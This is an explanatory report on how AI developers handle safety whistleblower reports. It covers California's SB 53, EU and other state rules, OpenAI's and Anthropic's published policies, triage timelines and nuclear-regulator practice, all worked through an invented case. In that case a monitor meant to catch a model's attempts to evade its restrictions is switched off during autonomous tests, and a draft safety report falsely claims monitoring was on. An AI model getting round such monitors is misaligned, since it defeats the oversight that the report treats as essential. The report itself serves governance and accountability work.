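# What an AI developer should do after a safety whistleblower speaks: investigation, retaliation and reform

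## From report to closure: the stages and the legal minimum

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports a danger or wrongdoing to the company, an authority or the public. Laws have long protected whistleblowers in government and finance, but those for artificial intelligence are recent. They mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People who work there can know of a fault in a model, or in how colleagues tested it, long before outsiders do. California gave some of them specific protection in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Connecticut and Illinois followed in 2026, and the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

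These laws mainly protect a person. The disclosure, meaning the content of what that person reports, is a separate matter, and the two can have quite different fates. Suppose a developer fires an engineer for warning about a model, and the engineer sues and wins. The court can award damages and legal fees. Nothing in the judgment repairs the model, which by then may have been on the market for a year or more. (The opposite can happen too: a company quietly fixes the fault and ruins the career of the employee who found it.)

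The remediation stage is everything a company does after a disclosure: sorting, investigating, protecting, correcting and closing. What happens to the danger depends on this stage, which the law regulates only lightly.

### An invented case

A developer in San Francisco, with a smaller office in Dublin, plans to release a new model in 21 days. Like its competitors, it has a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing and safeguarding its models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its framework, the developer promises to run a monitor during all safety tests. The monitor is a second program that reads what the model does during a task and flags any attempt to get around its restrictions.

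An engineer who maintains the test software finds in the logs that somebody switched the monitor off nine days ago for one group of tests, and that it is still off. In these tests the model writes and runs code by itself for hours, which is where there is most for a monitor to catch. The engineer asks the head of testing, who answers that the monitor slowed the runs, that the scores do not depend on it, and that there is no time to repeat anything. The draft safety report for the release states that monitoring was on throughout. On a Monday, the engineer, one of only six people who can read the logs, files a report through the company's anonymous channel.

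The case is hard because nobody has been harmed, because the head of testing may be right about the scores, and because of the date.

### The people who handle a report

Safety staff design and run the tests, so they can judge the engineer's claim faster than anyone else, but one of them made the decision the engineer is complaining about. Compliance staff usually run the reporting channel, keep the record and watch the deadlines, but few of them could say whether a test score would hold without a monitor. In-house lawyers advise on what the company must do and what it risks. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that their duty is to the company rather than to the whistleblower. This could deter people from using a channel run by the legal team.

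Executives control the release date, the budget and employees' careers. In the invented case, the head of testing reports to the executive who set the date. The board of directors can overrule the executives, and some boards have a safety committee, a few directors who follow safety closely. But directors mostly know only what executives send them, and a board that meets every few months can miss a problem that lasts three weeks.

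Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that a developer allows to test its models or examine its incidents. They bring expertise and have no stake in the release date, but they need the developer's permission for access and may want to be invited back. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation.

### Five steps

**Receive and sort.** Somebody has to read the report, record it, and decide how urgent it is and who must know. If this goes well, within a day or two a person who understands the tests has read the engineer's report, the logs are safe from deletion, and someone with the power to delay the release knows there may be a reason to do so. It can also go wrong without malice, for example if a clerk files the report as a grievance about a manager and forwards it to the head of testing for comment.

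**Investigation.** An investigation should end with a statement of which claims are substantiated (supported by the evidence) and which are not. The engineer's report contains at least two claims. The first, that the monitor was off, is a matter of record. The second, that the scores are therefore unreliable, is a technical judgement and could be wrong even if the first is right. Someone with no stake in the answer should assess each claim separately. If investigators instead ask only whether anybody broke a rule on purpose, which is easier to answer, they can conclude that nobody did without examining the scores.

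**Protecting the whistleblower** starts on the first day and continues after every other stage has ended. Retaliation is harmful treatment of a person because of a disclosure, including treatment short of dismissal. Only six people could have written the report, so colleagues will guess who did. If the engineer is left off the next model's test team, no document will give the reason. Protection has succeeded if, a year later, the engineer's work, pay and standing are what they would have been without the report. Researchers' estimates of how often companies fall short of this vary widely.

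**Correct.** A corrective action is a change that removes or reduces the problem. Here that could mean turning the monitor back on, repeating the affected tests, rewriting the false sentence in the draft and removing the head of testing's power to switch off the monitor without approval. Turning the monitor back on but releasing on schedule with the old scores would be a tempting but incomplete fix.

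**Verification and closure.** Closure is the recorded decision that a case needs no further work. Before a case is closed, someone other than the person who made the fix should check that it works, for instance by reading the next model's test logs. The developer then tells the engineer the result and the reasons for it. A case is closed prematurely if compliance records a change as made when a manager has only promised it.

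The stages follow a looser order in practice than on paper. With 21 days until the release, no investigator could finish before the company has to decide whether to hold it.

### The legal minimum in California and other states

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (METR, 2026). Training compute is often secret, so outsiders can't always tell which developers the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

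Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, contains the duties that matter after a report. A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously. It must give the whistleblower a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the whistleblower accuses of wrongdoing.

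Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

A covered employee can report on either of two grounds. One is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Our engineer could hardly show that. The other ground is a violation of SB 53 itself, which, according to LawAI, includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The broken promise about monitoring is therefore the stronger ground for the engineer's report.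 This is a little odd, because the engineer would have had less to report if the developer had promised less.

An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation covers only employees with "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. As LawAI reads the two clauses, someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under this section. Employees who do qualify have fairly strong protection in court. Once they show that the report contributed to the harmful treatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. LawAI puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at only $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

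Illinois has copied California's internal process almost word for word. Section 20(e) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the same anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as going beyond California. These duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois does add a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but the state's general whistleblower law protects reports of danger to the public. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says that in September 2026 the state attorney general invited AI workers to use a secure portal, anonymously if they wish.

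### The European deadlines and the federal proposals

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. That protection has applied since 2 August 2026, though the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that it may lag in some member states. The guide also notes that the Directive covers employees as well as contractors and suppliers, whom California's law does not cover.

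Under Article 9 of the Directive, a company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. A whistleblower can also go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office will confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

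Set against the invented case, the deadlines look like this. (The rows for the Directive suppose a colleague in Dublin making the same report.)

| Duty | Time allowed | Latest day in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: company acknowledges the report | 7 days | 7 |
| AI Office confirms receipt | 7 working days | 9 |
| AI Office states whether it is competent | 14 working days | 18 |
| **Planned release of the model** | | **21** |
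| SB 53: first update to the whistleblower | monthly | about 30 |
| SB 53: officers and directors see the disclosure | quarterly | about 90 |
| AI Office gives feedback | 3 months (exceptionally 6) | about 90 (180) |
| Directive: company gives feedback | 3 months after acknowledgement | about 97 |

Every deadline before the model's release concerns paperwork, so a company could meet them all and still start selling the model before its directors learn of the complaint.

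The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, giving the text its best chance of a vote. They also report that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. That draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

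In mid-October the amendment was still a proposal, and the defense bill existed in two versions, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares them. For Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment's main advantage is that it would protect a warning about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. That would help our engineer, though it would do little to protect a warning about the test scores.

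### Who investigates, and whether anything must change

California's law implies that there will be an investigation, since the company must send updates on one, but it has no rule about who conducts it. The exception for accused officers and directors only excludes them from the quarterly sharing. It does not stop them from choosing the investigator, and it does not mention managers below that rank, such as a head of testing. A court could one day interpret the word "reasonable" as filling some of these gaps. The EU Directive does require an impartial person or department to follow up on the report, though that person may be a company employee.

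Some of this silence is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain the power to check. It is less clear whether those bodies could act on a whistleblower's report. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. A developer also need not tell the Office about a danger that has not yet caused an incident.

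The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to obtain access to a model, require corrective or risk-mitigation measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But these powers are discretionary, so a report alone does not oblige the company to correct anything.

Connecticut may be an exception. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises the state's new law as requiring frontier developers to investigate reports for catastrophic risk and "take immediate action to eliminate dangers", which would go well beyond California's requirements. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes a milder duty for large developers to provide updates on investigations and mitigation, and Wilson Sonsini's lawyers say the law follows California's model. The milder reading seems likelier, because a one-line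 summary of a 74-page bill can easily turn a duty to report on actions into a duty to take them. A developer with staff in Connecticut should check the statute. Either way, the penalty is $1,000 per violation, according to Freshfields.

So in San Francisco the company could comply with every express rule on what to do with the report and still let the executive who set the release date pick the investigator, conclude that the scores are fine, release the model on day 21 and write to the engineer on day 30. It might well break SB 53 by ignoring its own framework, and again if it published the sentence about monitoring.

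## What AI developers' published policies promise

A developer can promise its staff more than the law requires, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that does so in some respects. OpenAI's policy covers every kind of concern, from fraud to unsafe models, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its safety framework. In the invented case, the wording of such a policy would largely determine whether the engineer's concern is investigated and who investigates it, but would do much less to ensure that the investigation finishes before the release.

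### OpenAI's two procedures

In the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct breaks a law or a company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Anyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors, can report either, and can do so anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. The Compliance team runs the hotline and can exchange messages with whistleblowers without learning who they are. SB 53 protects a narrower group of people, especially after late amendments restricted eligibility, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

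OpenAI describes a fairly conventional investigation for misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to one of its investigation teams, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. If the allegation is serious enough, it may tell the board's Audit Committee. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anybody broke a law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the whistleblower gets an update within 30 days of the report, and hears when the matter is resolved. For some complaints, such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check in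 with the whistleblower 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

The meeting with the manager is the weak point, because OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator but mentions no such check for the manager who helps settle the outcome. If the report is about a rushed release, the appropriate manager could be the person who set the release date.

AI safety concerns get a much looser procedure. OpenAI prefers that staff raise them in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts" to check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.

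If Compliance and the experts conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with the matter, they may take no further action. Otherwise they can escalate it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that leadership can overrule) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

So the review checks whether the right people knew enough, but not whether they made the right decision. There is a reasonable case for this, because many safety concerns are disagreements between competent people about thin evidence, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule the researchers. But even if the whistleblower is correct and the review is done properly, nothing may change, because an informed executive had already decided to accept the risk. OpenAI also sets no deadline for the review.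 The two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. A whistleblower with a safety concern can expect to be told when the review is over, and is warned that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction".

The category a report falls into therefore matters a great deal, and the boundary is unclear. OpenAI gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. Under misconduct, it lists violations of law and "intentional violations" of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Our engineer's report would fit both descriptions, since somebody deliberately switched off a monitor that the framework requires. OpenAI doesn't explain who chooses the category, though presumably Compliance does.

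Staff may still go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and the policy lists the California attorney general's hotline for reporting breaches of SB 53. OpenAI (2026) notes in its announcement of the policy that confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The engineer could therefore be much more confident taking the logs to the attorney general than to a journalist.

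For staff in Dublin, an appendix to OpenAI's policy names Compliance as the impartial function that EU law requires. It also forbids the company to reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except authorised staff without the whistleblower's consent, unless the law requires disclosure. Staff in San Francisco have only OpenAI's general promise to share names on a "strict need-to-know basis".

The January text appears current. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly rating of AI companies, still cited it in July.

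### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its framework

Anthropic published its policy on noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. (In one place, the Future of Life Institute dates the version it scored to 24 March.) Under the February version, informal conversations about a concern do not trigger an investigation, so an employee who wants one has to make a report. By default, the investigator is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of putting the Responsible Scaling Policy into practice, but the whistleblower may name another leader instead.

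The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lets staff make such reports anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is substantiated, and to document what it found. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will promptly notify the board and may also notify the public.

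The officer has other duties that conflict with investigating. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the framework where it is unclear and, together with the chief executive, decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. A complaint that a release broke the framework may well concern something the officer approved. Still, few people know the framework better or have more power to hold a model back. The right to name someone else helps, provided the whistleblower knows what part the officer played.

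The framework requires that one recipient of reports about the officer's own conduct be a board member. That is firmer than the December policy, which sent these reports to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

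A policy on noncompliance can cover only breaches of the framework it enforces. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so missing one would hardly count as noncompliance.

The framework is flexible about safeguards too. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report describing its current safeguards. It promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later risk report. If Anthropic had promised the engineer's monitor only in a risk report, switching it off would not necessarily violate the framework, as long as the change was recorded and disclosed in time. The engineer's complaint is clearer because the invented developer made a more explicit promise.

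About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewers could notice a report that nobody investigated, but they would not assess whether an investigation reached the right conclusion.

Separate policies cover other wrongdoing at Anthropic, such as fraud or harassment. These were not public in December 2025 and probably still aren't, since the Future of Life Institute listed only the noncompliance policy in July 2026.

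### What the other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's Code of Conduct names channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, and it applies to employees, contractors and other outside workers. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not public. Meta told the institute that it was developing a further procedure for breaches of its safety framework and for catastrophic risks. All reports under it would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is unusually specific about who would receive reports, but it does not include the board.

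xAI has said that its employees have protections for raising "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, it reported that its unpublished policy had no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving reports. Mistral states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report problems or fraud, but it has not published the policy either. Little had changed at Google, Meta and xAI since late 2025, when Future of Life Institute staff found much the same fragments.

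### Openness is not quality

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute have both assessed these companies, but they measured different things. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to publish whistleblowing policies, rates companies only on openness. A company is at level 0 if it discloses only that a policy exists, at level 1 if outsiders can read the policy, and at level 2 if it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, what the company corrected, and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

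By December 2025, two of the six developers that AIWI follows had published a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's was partial. None had reached level 2, although Anthropic had informally shared some figures on the use of its whistleblowing system during a review with METR, a third-party evaluator. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

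The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of AI companies' whistleblowing policies by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them taken from international standards and the EU Whistleblower Directive. It gives no points where it has no information. The earlier scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Public policy | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation process, July 2026 |
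|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | partial | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | no | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Meta | no | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| xAI | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mistral | no | not rated | 0.5 | 0 |

Google DeepMind scores about as well as the two companies that publish a policy, because the institute also counts what companies tell it in its survey. Meta, which is missing from the late-2025 survey, answered the next one and more than doubled its score without publishing its whistleblower policy. Outsiders cannot check these answers, and companies have an incentive to give flattering ones. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the survey's strongest description of independence, which says that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. But AIWI's *OpenAI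 Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which draws on the text of OpenAI's policy, concludes that the Compliance team's independence from lawyers, HR and executives "remains ambiguous".

The last column matters most for this report, and Anthropic's lead disappears there. The institute gives Anthropic full marks for provisions specific to AI safety, but none for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months or allowing an appeal.

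Some of the individual scores are doubtful, though. OpenAI gets 10 out of 10 for both deadlines, although it promises neither for AI safety concerns. It also gets zero for two-way anonymous communication, which its policy offers. It is worth checking a few scores against the policies before relying on the averages.

AIWI's assessment of OpenAI is more useful to someone drafting a policy, because it compares the text with specific recommendations. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations after reviewing its earlier three-page policy. It found that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

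AIWI also found no appeal for a whistleblower who disagrees with the outcome, and no direct route to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's policy also omits SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports, and a yearly notice to staff about their rights under that law. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this without writing it down. The omission still matters because an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what is written.

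Even a good policy is weak evidence of how a company treats people. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

### The invented case on a calendar

Suppose the developer in San Francisco had copied one of these policies, and count the Monday of the engineer's report as day 0.

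If the company uses OpenAI's policy and treats the report as misconduct, the engineer should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday. The conflict check should keep the head of testing away from the investigation. The investigator can confirm from the logs that the monitor was off, perhaps within a day, and must then decide whether this was a deliberate policy violation. The procedure does not require anyone to check the test scores.

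If the company treats the report as an AI safety concern, experts will at least look at the scores. But few people understand these tests, and the obvious experts work for the head of testing. They might end the review by saying that the head of testing is the right person to decide and had all the facts. The engineer can reasonably reply that whoever approves the release will lack enough information, because they will rely on a draft safety report that contains a false sentence about monitoring. By OpenAI's own standard, Compliance should therefore escalate the concern.

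Neither procedure covers the whole report. OpenAI's text doesn't prevent a company from splitting the report, and a company with a policy like this probably should, investigating the switched-off monitor as misconduct while experts review the scores.

Under Anthropic's policy, Monday's filing would count as a report, but the engineer's earlier conversation with the head of testing would not. The company would then have to investigate and, if the claim is substantiated, correct the problem. The logs are nearly enough to substantiate the claim about the monitor. However, the board gets prompt notice only if there is also a "material safety risk", which depends on whether the scores can be trusted. If the officer thinks they can, the board may first hear of the matter in a quarterly update, long after the release.

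If the company is a large frontier developer, SB 53 would add monthly and quarterly duties to either policy. OpenAI would probably still have to give the monthly updates even though it says a safety review is not a formal investigation, because the law also requires it to report what it has done in response to the whistleblower's concern.

| Day | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic | SB 53 |
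|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | acknowledgement (a target) | – | – | – |
| **21** | **release** | **release** | **release** | **release** |
| about 30 | update to the engineer | – | – | first monthly update to the engineer |
| about 90 | – | – | quarterly update to the board | officers and directors see the disclosure |
| no fixed day | findings; possible notice to the Audit Committee | review; possible escalation; word that the review is over | "prompt" investigation; "prompt" notice to the board of a substantiated material risk | end of the investigation |

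The only promise with a deadline before the release is to acknowledge the report. Everything that could change the release is in the bottom row. Under a policy that says "promptly", an officer could read the logs on Tuesday and tell the board on Thursday, or could still be collecting documents on day 40 and claim to be following the policy. Neither company promises to delay a release while a report is open.

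A developer could fix much of this with little effort by tying the deadline for safety reviews to the release date and by telling the board about a report when it arrives, rather than after someone has substantiated it. The comparison below leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral because they have not published a policy detailed enough to include.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the framework |
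|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigator** | an internal team, after a conflict check | none; Compliance reviews the concern with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, unless the whistleblower names another leader |
| **Deadline** | acknowledgement in 2 business days (a target); update within 30 days; none for findings | none | "promptly" |
| **Appeal** | none | none | none |
| **Board notice** | Audit Committee, at the company's discretion | Safety and Security Committee, at the company's discretion | quarterly for all reports; promptly for a substantiated material risk |
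| **Published outcomes** | none promised | none promised | public notice of a substantiated material risk, at the company's discretion |

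## Receiving and sorting a report, and acting before the facts are in

When the engineer in the invented case files the report, the monitor has been off for nine days, and each further day adds test results that may be worthless. The company does not yet know whether the engineer is right, but it has to decide what to do in the meantime, and it will lose some options if it waits. For example, if it routinely deletes test logs after 14 days, the record of who switched off the monitor will be gone by Saturday.

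No law sets a deadline for these early decisions. Seventy-two hours is reasonable here because it is long enough to check a simple fact and leaves 18 days before the release.

### Whether the report arrives at all

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the whistleblowing hotlines of nearly 250 large American companies. Soltes drew 250 firms at random from 685 in two stock indexes and, over two months in 2017, sent them four questions online, each about possible misconduct. One asked whether holding back invoices was all right, which could be accounting fraud. Another asked about lending the company car park to a school attended by a city councillor's child, which could be a bribe. The other two concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and a manager who favoured staff who drank with a client. Soltes also checked whether the phone lines and web pages worked. An earlier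 version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the method in more detail.

One firm in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong page. One company accepted "anonymous" emails only from its own staff accounts. At another, the employee who answered the hotline thought the caller had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Separately, 13% of firms discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct.

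Once a question got through, about nine firms in ten answered within two weeks, which is better than critics of hotlines would expect. Most firms asked for more information, but Soltes did not give it to them, so we can't tell from the study how well they would have investigated. Soltes also cites an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose team discovered more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, that could have exposed a theft. The company lost over $100,000, but might have lost $7,000 if it had acted on the first call.

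A developer can repeat the basic test with little effort by having someone outside the compliance team send a test report from a personal phone once a month and time the reply.

### The first 72 hours

| Within | Step | In the invented case (report filed on Monday at 9 a.m.) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Log the report and reply | Compliance stores the exact text under a case number and asks which test runs are affected |
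| 8 hours | Check conflicts | Compliance excludes the head of testing and the executive who set the release date |
| 24 hours | Preserve evidence | An administrator outside the test team copies the logs and suspends their deletion |
| 24 hours | Remove dangers that are cheap to remove | The monitor goes back on |
| 48 hours | Check the plainest fact and sort the claims | Someone independent of the test team reads the copied logs |
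| 72 hours | Decide on costlier interim measures | A duty executive decides whether to pause the tests or delay the release |

These steps can happen in any order, except that the administrator should copy the logs before anyone touches the monitor, in case changing the setting overwrites its history.

The conflict check should cover everyone with something to lose, including people the report does not name. The engineer complains only about the head of testing, but the executive who set the release date would have to explain a delay. The company therefore needs to appoint a duty executive in advance, a senior person with no stake in the release. If it waits until a report arrives, it will probably end up with whoever is in charge of the product.

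Few people need to know that a report exists, and even fewer need to know who wrote it. The law firm Debevoise, which advises companies, recommends in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that investigators who know a whistleblower's identity keep it from others, to reduce the risk of retaliation and of tainting the investigation. Interim measures make this harder, because if a monitor is turned back on the day after a report, the test team can infer that somebody complained. To make the reason less obvious, the duty executive could order a check of the monitoring settings in every test group. The head of testing could still easily guess who made the report, since the engineer has already asked him or her about the monitor, but the company would not be confirming that guess.

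### Sorting the claims

A report may allege that somebody broke a rule, that a system is dangerous or that a manager treated the writer badly, and many reports combine these. How the developer classifies a report determines who reads it next. HR staff can handle a grievance but can't judge whether a test score is sound, and safety researchers shouldn't be the ones to discipline anyone.

If the engineer had also complained that the head of testing shouted at people, HR might treat the whole report as a grievance, record an apology and close the case without anyone opening the logs.

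Soltes came across a mild version of this when two firms answered the question about invoices by telling the writer to take it up with HR, although most firms recognised it as a financial matter. The mistake is easy to make because so many reports are about HR matters. NAVEX sells hotline and case-management systems. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), nearly half of the reports its customers received in 2025 concerned workplace conduct, and fewer than 1% concerned product quality and safety.

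Compliance teams can also lose track of cases wrongly marked as closed, because they have no reason to ask what happened to them. Depending on the category, NAVEX's customers closed between 15% and 25% of reports within a day. NAVEX warns that in many of these cases, staff have only passed the report to another department, which is still looking into it.

A few rules would prevent most of this. Compliance should label each claim in a report separately and handle the whole report as quickly as its most serious claim requires. It would then label the engineer's claims as a possible breach of the safety framework (the monitor), a technical risk (the scores) and a possible false statement to the public (the draft safety report). Anyone may raise the urgency of a claim, but only someone who understands the tests may lower it. Passing a claim to another team should never close it. This last rule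 is especially important at a company like OpenAI, where the separate track for safety concerns does not lead to a formal investigation.

OpenAI reasonably warns its staff that it might not be able to investigate further if a report is too vague. Debevoise still advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless one may contain a single legitimate concern. Compliance can ask an anonymous whistleblower for details through the hotline, but many never see the question. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, the whistleblower returned to the system in only 31% of anonymous cases. So the company should check whatever it can without an answer before closing a case.

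### How nuclear regulators sort by urgency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a well-documented process for sorting safety allegations. It accepts them from workers and the public, and sets no minimum standard of evidence. An allegation does not have to describe a broken rule. For example, the NRC accepts complaints that workers are afraid to raise safety problems, although no regulation forbids a workplace climate of that kind.

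The first step is to judge how urgent the report is. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the employee who receives an allegation tells a supervisor and a specialist coordinator, and they assess whether it may involve an "overriding safety issue". This means an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. The employee should send the coordinator a written record within five days.

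A review board then decides how serious each concern is and who will examine it. The board has at least three members, including a senior manager as chair. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend in cases of alleged wrongdoing. The board normally meets within 30 days, or as soon as possible if there may be an overriding safety issue. If that is too slow, managers can act at once, and the board meets afterwards to affirm what they did and plan next steps. It meets again if new information changes its understanding of the concern.

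Thirty days would be too long for a developer with 21 days left, but the rule for urgent cases suits AI developers well. It lets managers make a situation safe without waiting to find out who was right.

The distinction also helps in deciding how much to involve the people who run the plant. When a concern needs immediate action, the NRC asks the plant's operator to look into it straight away. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained around 2009 that the NRC was sending far too many allegations back to operators, but accepted that operators have to be involved when the danger is immediate. Similarly, the duty executive can tell the head of testing to switch on the monitor without letting them judge the complaint.

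### How many reports turn out to be true

In 2025, the median organisation in NAVEX's data substantiated 44% of its reports, at least in part. The rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. These figures cover 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports, but NAVEX earns money from hotlines, and its customers decide what counts as substantiated. NAVEX also leaves out cases that ended with "insufficient information", which probably inflates the rates, especially for anonymous reports.

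The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unlike NAVEX, does not sell hotlines. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, it substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors over the previous five years, and 47% of those about other users of nuclear materials. (It counts individual concerns, and one allegation often contains two or three.) Independent academic figures are hard to find. A well-known 2018 academic study of hotlines used NAVEX's data, as the company notes in *Hotlines and Headlines*.

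The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which members of corporate audit committees found the same allegation less credible when it was anonymous than when it came with a name. They often chose not to investigate the anonymous version, even if it was very serious. In what looks like the same experiment, summarised by strategy+business, directors were willing to spend an average of $24,000 investigating the anonymous complaint and $40,000 investigating the named one.

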